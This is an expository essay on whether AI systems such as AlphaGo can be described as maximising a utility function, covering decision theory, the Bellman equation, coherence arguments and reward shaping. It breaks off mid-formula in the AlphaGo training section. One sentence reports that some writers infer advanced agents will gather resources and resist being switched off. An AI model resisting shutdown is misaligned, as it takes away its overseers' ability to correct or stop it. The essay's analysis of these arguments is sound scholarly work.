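# Utility-function maximisation as a model of AI systems: AlphaGo and networks trained by gradient descent

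## Utility, reward and value, and three readings of the claim

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to describe and judge the choices people make when they are unsure of the outcome. Some writers on artificial intelligence also describe capable AI systems as maximisers of a utility function.

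AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, is a favourite example. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. Human experts had expected a strong opponent to build up a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo often didn't. During the match, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of the risks of advanced AI, offered an explanation in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He argued that territory was not part of AlphaGo's "actual utility function of 'win the game'", so points beyond those needed to win added no utility. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partially invalidated his analysis, although some of it still held for chess programs, which had been clearly superhuman for years.

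A reader of the forum LessWrong later made a broader suggestion, commenting on a dialogue in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over whether expected utility theory has produced any successful predictions. The reader proposed the Bellman equation as "a basic expression of consistent utilities". This equation is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. In the reader's view, the learning methods that engineers have built around the equation, including the one behind DeepMind's Atari-playing networks, are all applications of utility theory.

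Both remarks depend on how utility relates to two other quantities, reward and value, and the three need separate definitions.

### Utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and free 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving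 it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order.

A utility maximiser's choice also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose one move in Go gives a 0.9 chance of winning by half a point and otherwise loses by half a point, while another gives a 0.8 chance of winning by twenty points and otherwise loses by twenty. A player whose utility is 1 for any win and 0 for any loss chooses the first move. A player whose utility is the margin in points chooses the second, because its expected margin is 12 points against 0.4. Yudkowsky drew this contrast between AlphaGo and the human picture of strong play.

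In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. Their theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities, and it allows lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. It assumes four things about the preferences:

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
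- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from preferences. In its example, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention,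 like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, preserves the ranking of lotteries, and no other change is guaranteed to do so. In a game with only two outcomes, every utility function that puts a win above a loss is therefore equivalent to the one that gives them 1 and 0, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of winning.

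People's preferences can violate these conditions. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so the two preferences together violate independence, and no utility function over sums of money fits them. A defender of the theory can restore the fit by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a different outcome, worse than plain "nothing".

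The theorem shows only that one can represent the agent's preferences as maximising expected utility. The agent need not have calculated anything. According to another encyclopedia entry, also called *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". Concluding that the agent really has a utility function requires a further premise, which philosophers call the Reality Condition, and several of them reject it. One can also represent the same agent as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility, so it is unclear why the representation as a maximiser should be the true one. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that we cannot use such theorems to determine what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are.

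How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition treat preferences as a summary of choices, so for them there is nothing to discover beyond a utility function that fits the choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, a utility function can fit a machine's choices without showing what explains them, and finding the explanation means examining the program.

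### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in a state at each moment, such as a position on the board, and takes an action, such as a move. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Designers often discount it by multiplying each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.

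He and Cevher (2024), in *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*, link the two kinds of value with a pair of equations. Write V for the value of a state, Q for the value of an action in a state, π for the policy, r for the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

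The Bellman equation, in the form that this debate concerns, replaces the average over actions in the second line with the best action:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

In words, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, provided that the agent picks the best action. With γ below 1, exactly one value function satisfies this equation everywhere, and any policy that always takes the action with the highest value under it is optimal. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* present this result as the fundamental theorem of the subject. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, a setting in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action.)

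For example, suppose a win brings a reward of 1, everything else brings 0, and there is no discounting. From position A, a player can move to B, where the chance of winning is 0.6, or to C, where it is 0.5, so V(A) = max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6. If the player tossed a coin between the two moves, the value of A would be 0.55, because value depends on how the agent will act. Now suppose a program starts with arbitrary guesses of 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, and in each round replaces every guess with the value given by the right-hand side of the equation. After one round, B and C are correct because they depend directly on the game's result, but A is 0.9, the old guess for B. After a second round, A is 0.6 and all three values satisfy the equation. Engineers call this procedure value iteration, and the LessWrong reader had it in mind when describing how random utilities, gradually made consistent,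 lead to optimal behaviour. A system's Bellman consistency is how closely its own estimates for successive states fit the equation.

In this example the reader's suggestion works well. The reward at the end of the game serves as the utility of the outcome, and the value of a position is the expected utility of playing on from it. But the equation takes the reward as given. If the player receives a reward of 1 for a loss instead of a win, the value of B becomes 0.4, the value of C stays at 0.5, and C becomes the best move from A. These values are as consistent as the original ones. A Bellman-consistent set of values is therefore correct relative to some reward, but the equation does not determine which reward that should be.

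Some reasonable sets of utilities also fail to fit the Bellman equation. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a walker who follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can never climb back, and the paper also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. These utilities do not look irrational, but no fixed decision process with three states can reproduce them while satisfying the equation. The equation assumes that the worth of a whole history is a sum of rewards collected step by step under a fixed discount, which von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need to assume. It is better described as utility theory for a special class of problems, which includes Go because everything in the game depends on the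 final result.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

So far the values have been entries in a list, one for each state. Go has far too many positions for that, so modern systems use a neural network instead. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The input might encode a board position, and the output might be a probability for each legal move or a single estimate of the chance of winning. Programmers choose how the layers are arranged. Training then sets the weights, which number in the billions in large networks.

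Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what the designers want. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights at once, each by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w, and the target is 0.6. If w is 0.8 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0.04 and its slope is 0.4. A step of one tenth of the slope lowers w to 0.76 and the loss to 0.0256. Real training repeats such steps many times. In reinforcement learning, the designers derive the loss from reward, for example by penalising value estimates that violate the Bellman equation, or by raising the probability of actions that were followed by high returns.

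The loss is part of the training procedure, and the finished network can run without it. After the step above, only the number 0.76 remains, with no record of the target or the squared error. A large network might come to contain something resembling its training objective, but the procedure does not put it there directly. The alignment researcher Alex Turner bases a thesis about reward on this point, and researchers in the field disagree about it.

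### Three readings

"AlphaGo maximises a utility function" can now mean at least three things.

On the behavioural reading, the system's choices can be described as maximising some utility function. This reading would be supported if a single, fairly simple utility function predicted the choices better than other descriptions do, especially in unfamiliar situations. The function has to be simple because, if outcomes can be described in ever finer detail, as is done to make the Allais choices consistent with expected utility maximisation, the claim could become true of any behaviour.

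The training reading is a claim about the system's history, namely that some process adjusted its parameters to raise expected reward. The evidence is the training code and records of how reward changed during training.

In the mechanistic reading, the utility function is inside the system, which estimates how good outcomes are and uses those estimates to choose. Evidence for this would be an internal quantity that tracks how good outcomes are, along with experiments showing that altering it changes the system's choice in the expected direction.

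A simple device can fit one of these readings without fitting the others. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. A utility function that peaks at 20 degrees predicts most of this behaviour, but the thermostat doesn't estimate what will happen if the heating runs, and nobody trained it. The prediction also fails in one respect. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room overshoots 20 degrees, whereas a true maximiser of that function would have switched the heating off earlier.

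A lookup table is a harder case because it can behave flawlessly. Suppose a table lists a best move for every position in noughts and crosses. It plays exactly as a perfect maximiser of the result would, though it contains only positions and moves. Whether the training reading holds depends on how the table was made. It holds if a search procedure kept changing entries at random and retained the changes that won more games, but fails if a programmer copied the moves from a book, even though the two tables could be identical. A change in the rules would distinguish either table from a program that works out its moves from the worth of the final positions. If three in a row now loses, the table still gives the old moves, whereas the program needs only new numbers for those positions.

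A system can also satisfy the mechanistic or training reading without behaving like a maximiser. A program that estimates its chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate, satisfies the mechanistic reading. If its estimates are poor, it will still lose to beginners, and nobody watching would describe it as a maximiser of wins. Similarly, a network that gradient descent has only begun to train satisfies the training reading, because the process has adjusted its weights towards reward, but it still plays badly.

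Yudkowsky's essay makes the behavioural claim carefully. He argued that a human master should predict a modern chess program's next move exactly as they would predict the output of a time machine that looks into the future and returns a move that leads to a win. Real programs fall short of the time machine, but a human cannot tell in advance where. Early chess programs were different because people could explain their moves by quirks, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. The claim depends on the observer, because a stronger program might well spot errors that a human misses. Yudkowsky also granted that "there's a way AlphaGo's move was computed", and the time machine does not describe that computation. The essay goes further when it discusses what was or was not "explicitly encoded" in AlphaGo's utility function, which implies that the program contains one. A few games cannot establish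 whether it does. AlphaGo's published design, which combines a search through future moves with learned estimates of who is winning, is much better evidence on that question.

In the later dialogue, Yudkowsky made an openly mechanistic prediction. He said that "a large blob of layers" trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible paths through time, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. His main evidence was that natural selection, by optimising hard for reproduction, had produced humans who think this way. Ngo answered that a theory this deep should be backed by successful advance predictions, and later doubted that the abstraction was defined well enough to yield any. When Ngo cited the central limit theorem as the kind of success that probability theory can show, Yudkowsky replied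 that he could then claim every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility as a success. He called this move "cheap and indeed invalid", and hardly relevant to whether such things appear inside advanced AI systems.

That reply also applies to the suggestion about the Bellman equation, which the reader posted in response to this exchange. The success of value iteration and related methods shows that engineers can use consistent utilities to design a training method that works. Whether a network trained by such a method computes utilities of its own is a separate question, which has to be answered with evidence from the network itself.

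## What theorems say about describing behaviour as utility maximisation

On the behavioural reading, we find out whether a system maximises a utility function by looking at its choices. According to a well-known argument, we can know without looking that the choices of every sufficiently capable agent fit a utility function. The reasoning is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it wants, and a sufficiently capable agent would not do that.

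### The argument from exploitation

Circular preferences are the simplest case. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose they hold an apple and will pay a penny for any swap to a fruit they prefer. They pay to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, and end up with the apple again, three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The loss can happen without anyone deliberately exploiting the preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

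Circular preferences violate transitivity, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Defenders of the argument hold that every other departure from expected utility maximisation brings a similar loss. They call a strategy dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then has three steps:

1. Unless an agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
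2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of such agents will fit expected utility maximisation.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, since an agent could avoid dominated strategies without containing anything like a utility function. Many writers nevertheless infer from it that advanced agents will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, gather resources and resist being switched off.

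### The gap at completeness

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, checked the theorems people had cited for the first step and found none that establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and later relatives by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, identify the preferences that fit an expected utility maximiser, but they are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility maximisation, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

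The first step therefore needs a separate money pump for each condition. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022. EJT concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson assumes it in his pumps for the other conditions.

An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have what EJT calls a preferential gap rather than indifference, and their preferences are incomplete.

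A money pump can exploit this gap. The agent starts with the egg. Someone offers to swap the egg for the album, then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, so it could end up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. EJT answers that the agent can adopt a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent is no worse off for following the rule, because it had no preference between the two.

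EJT also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule did force such a choice. The agent would have to reject B because B is worse than some earlier option A, and take C even though C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything still on offer would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A when it had the chance.

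Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on options it gave up earlier. EJT replies that the argument about AI requires a prediction about what machines will do, and that a machine could easily take its earlier choices into account.

Several readers objected that decision theory is about outward behaviour, and that an agent following EJT's rule looks from the outside like an agent with complete preferences. That is true of a single run, but two runs together can be inconsistent with complete preferences over the prizes. In the first run, the agent starts with the egg, swaps it for the album and refuses the egg minus a dollar. In the second, it starts with the album, never sees the full egg, and accepts the egg minus a dollar. To fit both runs, a utility function over the three prizes would have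 to rank the album at least as high as the egg, the egg above the egg minus a dollar, and the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the album, which is impossible. A utility function that also took account of the offers the agent had already refused could fit both runs, but its outcomes would no longer be just prizes.

Another reader found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Suggestions included a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, one that copies incomplete human values, and one that has learned in training to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. These are only sketches, but they make it plausible that a designer could want a system with incomplete preferences.

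### A pressure towards consistency

The philosopher Adam Bales, who commented on a draft of EJT's essay, doubts other parts of the argument. Continuity has no true money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster, but it gets a lower risk in return and never suffers a sure loss.

Bales also doubts that advanced systems will always avoid exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies survive this because few people can run a money pump on them, and a fraudster has easier methods, such as lying. Full consistency also requires too much computation, since no computer can work out the expected utility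 of every act over detailed descriptions of the world. Bales would accept a weaker claim, that development pushes AI systems towards consistency, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar claim. Someone who values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably become more consistent by settling on about twelve, rather than by coming to value some exact sequence of trades. Greater consistency would then usually mean less waste and more effective pursuit of roughly the original goals. According to AI Impacts, an agent can reform itself this way only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to matter and motivate it to change, and it can alter its own preferences. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.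 A Go program meets none of these requirements during a game, so any pressure towards consistency has to come from its designers and its training.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might be empty, because any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. AI Impacts credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 whenever the robot does what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a version for reinforcement learning, in which any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of +1 for the action that policy takes and −1 for any other.

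A slightly longer construction shows that the values are as arbitrary as the policy. Take an environment in which each action leads to a definite next state and every episode ends after a fixed number of steps, and count the step number as part of the state. Choose any policy that picks one action in each state. Then choose any numbers V for the states, with V = 0 at the end. Without discounting, let the reward be:

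r(s, a) = V(s) − V(s′) if the policy takes action a in state s

r(s, a) = V(s) − V(s′) − 1 if it does not

Here s′ is the state the action leads to. The value of an action is its reward plus V(s′). This equals V(s) for the policy's action and V(s) − 1 for every other action. The policy's action is therefore always best, and the Bellman equation holds in every state. If chance affects the next state, the expected value of V(s′) replaces V(s′).

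For example, suppose a program can move from A to B or C, and from either of those only to the end. Its policy is to move to B, and we assign arbitrary values of 5 to A, 2 to B and 7 to C. The move to B earns 5 − 2 = 3 and the last step earns 2, for a total of 5. The move to C earns 5 − 7 − 1 = −3, where the 1 is the penalty for departing from the policy, and the last step earns 7, for a total of 4. Moving to B is therefore optimal, even though C has the higher value. In general, each step subtracts V(s′) and the next step adds it back, so an episode's total is the value of the starting state minus the number of departures from the policy.

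A program that always plays the worst move in Go maximises a reward of this kind too. But we had to know the program's policy before we could write the reward down, so the reward does not help us predict anything. The behavioural reading requires a fairly simple utility function to exclude such cases.

Defenders of the exploitation argument reply that they never had such functions in mind. They argue that training based on results will penalise running in circles, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that values a peculiar sequence of its own movements. They may well be right, but their reply adds a premise about training to an argument that was supposed to rest only on consistency. Shah's objection was that this premise does not follow from the theorems.

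The claim does rule out some behaviour once the outcomes are fixed in advance. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using Afriat's theorem, a classic result from economics, as an exact test of an AI model's choices. The theorem concerns someone who repeatedly buys a basket of goods at given prices and with a given budget. Suppose they choose basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost less, and on another day choose basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost less. No utility function that ranks more goods above fewer can explain both purchases. The theorem shows that the purchases fit such a function if and only if they contain no contradiction of this sort, including contradictions that run through a chain of several baskets. The paper stresses that a model can pass with a terrible utility function, because the test only checks whether its choices are consistent.

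### When only the final outcome counts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the same idea to decisions over time in his 2024 essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. He assigns utility only to the final state, whereas Shah's construction assigns it at every step.

His example is a game with whole numbers from 0 to 99. A player has ten turns to change a number, and only the final number earns points. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. An operation that does not apply, or that would leave the permitted range, has no effect. From 23 the player can therefore reach 23, 25, 22 or 70. If V(n, t) is the best final score available from number n at time t, then:

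V(23, 5) = max{ V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6) }

This is the Bellman equation with no immediate reward. It holds whatever the final numbers are worth, because the points enter only at the last step, so we can check a player's estimates without knowing its goal. For example, if the player values 23 at 40 points on turn 5, but its highest estimate for the four numbers it can reach from there is 30, then no table of points makes all its estimates correct.

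Most systems do not show us their estimates, so Wentworth also asks which policies could come from a consistent set of values. Consider a system that makes three choices at time 1:

- holding a cookie, it swaps it for a carrot when it could keep the cookie;
- holding a carrot, it swaps it for a pizza when it could keep the carrot;
- holding a pizza, it swaps it for a cookie when it could keep the pizza.

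Suppose the system always picks the option with the higher value and chooses at random between equal values. Since its choices never vary, the values at time 2 must satisfy V(carrot) > V(cookie), V(pizza) > V(carrot) and V(cookie) > V(pizza). Together these imply V(cookie) > V(cookie), which is impossible. If the system can instead break ties in a fixed way, each > becomes ≥, and all three values must be equal. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, so it explains nothing. We also can't avoid the problem by treating "a pizza that used to be a carrot" as a separate outcome, because the final state does not record where the pizza came from.

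*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a follow-up from the same year, generalises the example to environments without chance. It proves that a policy whose contradictory choices connect all the final states can be optimal only if every final state is worth the same, and that no other policy has this property. One such policy always stays where it is, even though it could move anywhere. Staying at X is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y, and staying at Y is optimal only if the reverse is true. If a policy is only close to optimal, contradictory choices between two outcomes imply that they are worth nearly the same. The proof works only if the agent always knows what state it is in.

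How much the condition rules out depends on the environment. One commenter on related work observed that it rules out almost nothing when the states form a tree, so that only one path leads to each of them. Give each final state a utility of minus the number of times an agent must depart from the policy to reach it, which is well defined because there is only one path. Following the policy from any state adds no further departures, so the policy is optimal. Shah's construction works again because the final state now contains the whole history. Text generation is such a tree if the state is the text so far, because each new word or fragment extends the text and nothing is deleted. On that description, every language model that picks its next word by a fixed rule satisfies the condition.

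Go suits Wentworth's approach because the game is scored only at the end. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same board position, so the positions do not form a tree, although complete records of games do. The condition can rule out behaviour in Go mainly because we can say in advance which outcomes count. If only the result matters, a player can prefer winning, prefer losing or be indifferent. Suppose that, against a perfect opponent, a program keeps a forced win in one position and gives one up in another. The first choice is inconsistent with preferring to lose and the second with preferring to win, so only indifference fits both exactly. Any program that makes such mistakes will fail the strict test. Measuring how closely a program satisfies the condition is more useful, and researchers have done this for Go and chess engines.

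### Why behaviour does not reveal a unique reward

Suppose now that a program does play perfectly. Its behaviour would still not tell us which reward it maximises. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change an environment's rewards without changing the optimal policy, now known as potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 at the end of an episode. Then add a bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

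F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every episode that begins in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

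In Go, with no discounting, the potential could be a hundredth of a point for every stone the program has captured so far. The program would earn a little for each capture and lose it all when the game ended. A perfect player with this reward would choose among the same best moves as one rewarded only for winning, even though it might seem to like capturing stones.

Shaping also explains why the values in the earlier construction can be arbitrary. The term V(s) − V(s′) in that construction is the shaping bonus for a potential of −V. The penalty of 1 for each departure from the policy makes the policy optimal, and the shaping bonus sets the values to whatever we choose.

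We can learn more from imperfect players, because how often a player makes a mistake may indicate how much value it loses. If a player chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between their values, we can work out those differences. But shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the differences stay the same. Joar Skalse and co-authors later classified the ambiguity that remains under different kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They found that several reward functions can fit equally well even when the data are unlimited.

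Watching the player under new rules, as with the lookup table for noughts and crosses, can help separate some of the candidate utility functions. It can't separate candidates that differ only by shaping, because the shaping bonuses cancel whichever moves lead to which positions. Observed behaviour therefore leaves much more freedom in choosing a utility function than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which leaves only the zero point and the unit of utility arbitrary. Their theorem assumes that we know the agent's preferences between all possible lotteries, whereas an observer sees only the choices that come up.

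### What rewards cannot express

In every case so far, some reward fits the given policy. Designers instead start with a goal and need a reward that expresses it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. If a goal is just a particular deterministic policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, for the reasons already given.

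In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. For each kind of goal, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has only two states, with two actions in each. Suppose the designer allows the agent to use action 2 in either state, but not in both. The designer then wants three of the four possible policies to be optimal and the fourth to be worse. If using action 1 everywhere is optimal, and switching to action 2 in the second state is also optimal, then both actions must be equally good in the second state. By the same reasoning, they are equally good in the first. Using action 2 in both states is therefore also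 optimal, so the reward does not exclude the forbidden policy.

A Markov reward can meet the weaker requirement that every acceptable policy score higher than the forbidden one. If each state comes up once and action 2 loses one point, the acceptable policies score 0, −1 and −1, while the forbidden one scores −2. But this reward also ranks the acceptable policies, which the designer did not want. A reward that could depend on the agent's history would solve the problem by subtracting a point only for the second use of action 2. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a given goal and environment, or determine that none exists.

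*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) similarly finds that Markov rewards can express some but not most goals in each of three classes: goals that combine several objectives, goals that involve an attitude to risk, and goals about what remains possible, such as always being able to return to the start.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a reward is enough. It starts with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, each history has a utility u, and the reward for each new step can be defined as the change in u. The hypothesis is then true, but only in a weak sense, because the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with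 limited memory may be unable to compute it.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, an observation followed by an action, and let t·A be history A with that step placed in front of it. The condition requires that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whichever two histories they are:

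u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories has the extra step in front of it, even if it likes one of them much more than the other. The reward follows in one line. Rearranging the equation gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B), so this quantity is the same for every history and depends only on the step t. Call it r(t), and the utility of any history becomes the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

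u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

The five conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The discount may vary from step to step, as the cliff walker in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* required. The theorem also determines the reward except for its unit. This is compatible with reward shaping because Bowling and colleagues assume that we know the agent's preferences between all finite histories, including unfinished ones and ones that its environment would never produce. A shaping bonus can change how unfinished histories rank, even when it doesn't change the best way to act.

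Completeness is again the most debatable of the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that expressing a goal as a reward rules out goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples, and the egg and the wedding album would be another. A preference for winning at Go avoids this problem because an undiscounted reward given only for winning expresses it completely.

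## How AlphaGo chooses a move

A preference for winning at Go can be written in one line. In the AlphaGo design that DeepMind published in January 2016, the reward is +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and 0 at every earlier step. The difficulty is working out which move leads to a win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later used a similar approach.

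In principle the Bellman equation solves the problem. Every position s has an optimal value v\*(s), which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there, as seen by the player whose turn it is:

v\*(s) = the result, if the game is over

v\*(s) = max over moves a of { −v\*(s′) }, otherwise

Here s′ is the position after move a. There is no discount and no reward before the end, so the right-hand side contains only the value of the next position. The minus sign appears because the opponent moves next, and a position good for the opponent is equally bad for the player. In principle, a computer could start from the finished games and work backwards, but there are too many to work through. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰ sequences, a number with 360 digits.

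AlphaGo uses trained networks to make the search smaller in two ways. It stops looking ahead after some number of moves and estimates who is winning, and it mostly searches a few likely moves in each position.

### Training the parts

The policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program. This training only imitated human moves and did not use the result of the game.

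The team also trained a much simpler rollout policy, which uses only small patterns of stones. It matches the human move 24% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds to pick a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo uses it to play games out to the end quickly.

Next, the team copied the policy network and trained the copy by policy gradient, on games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the weights ρ changed at every move in proportion to:

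z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

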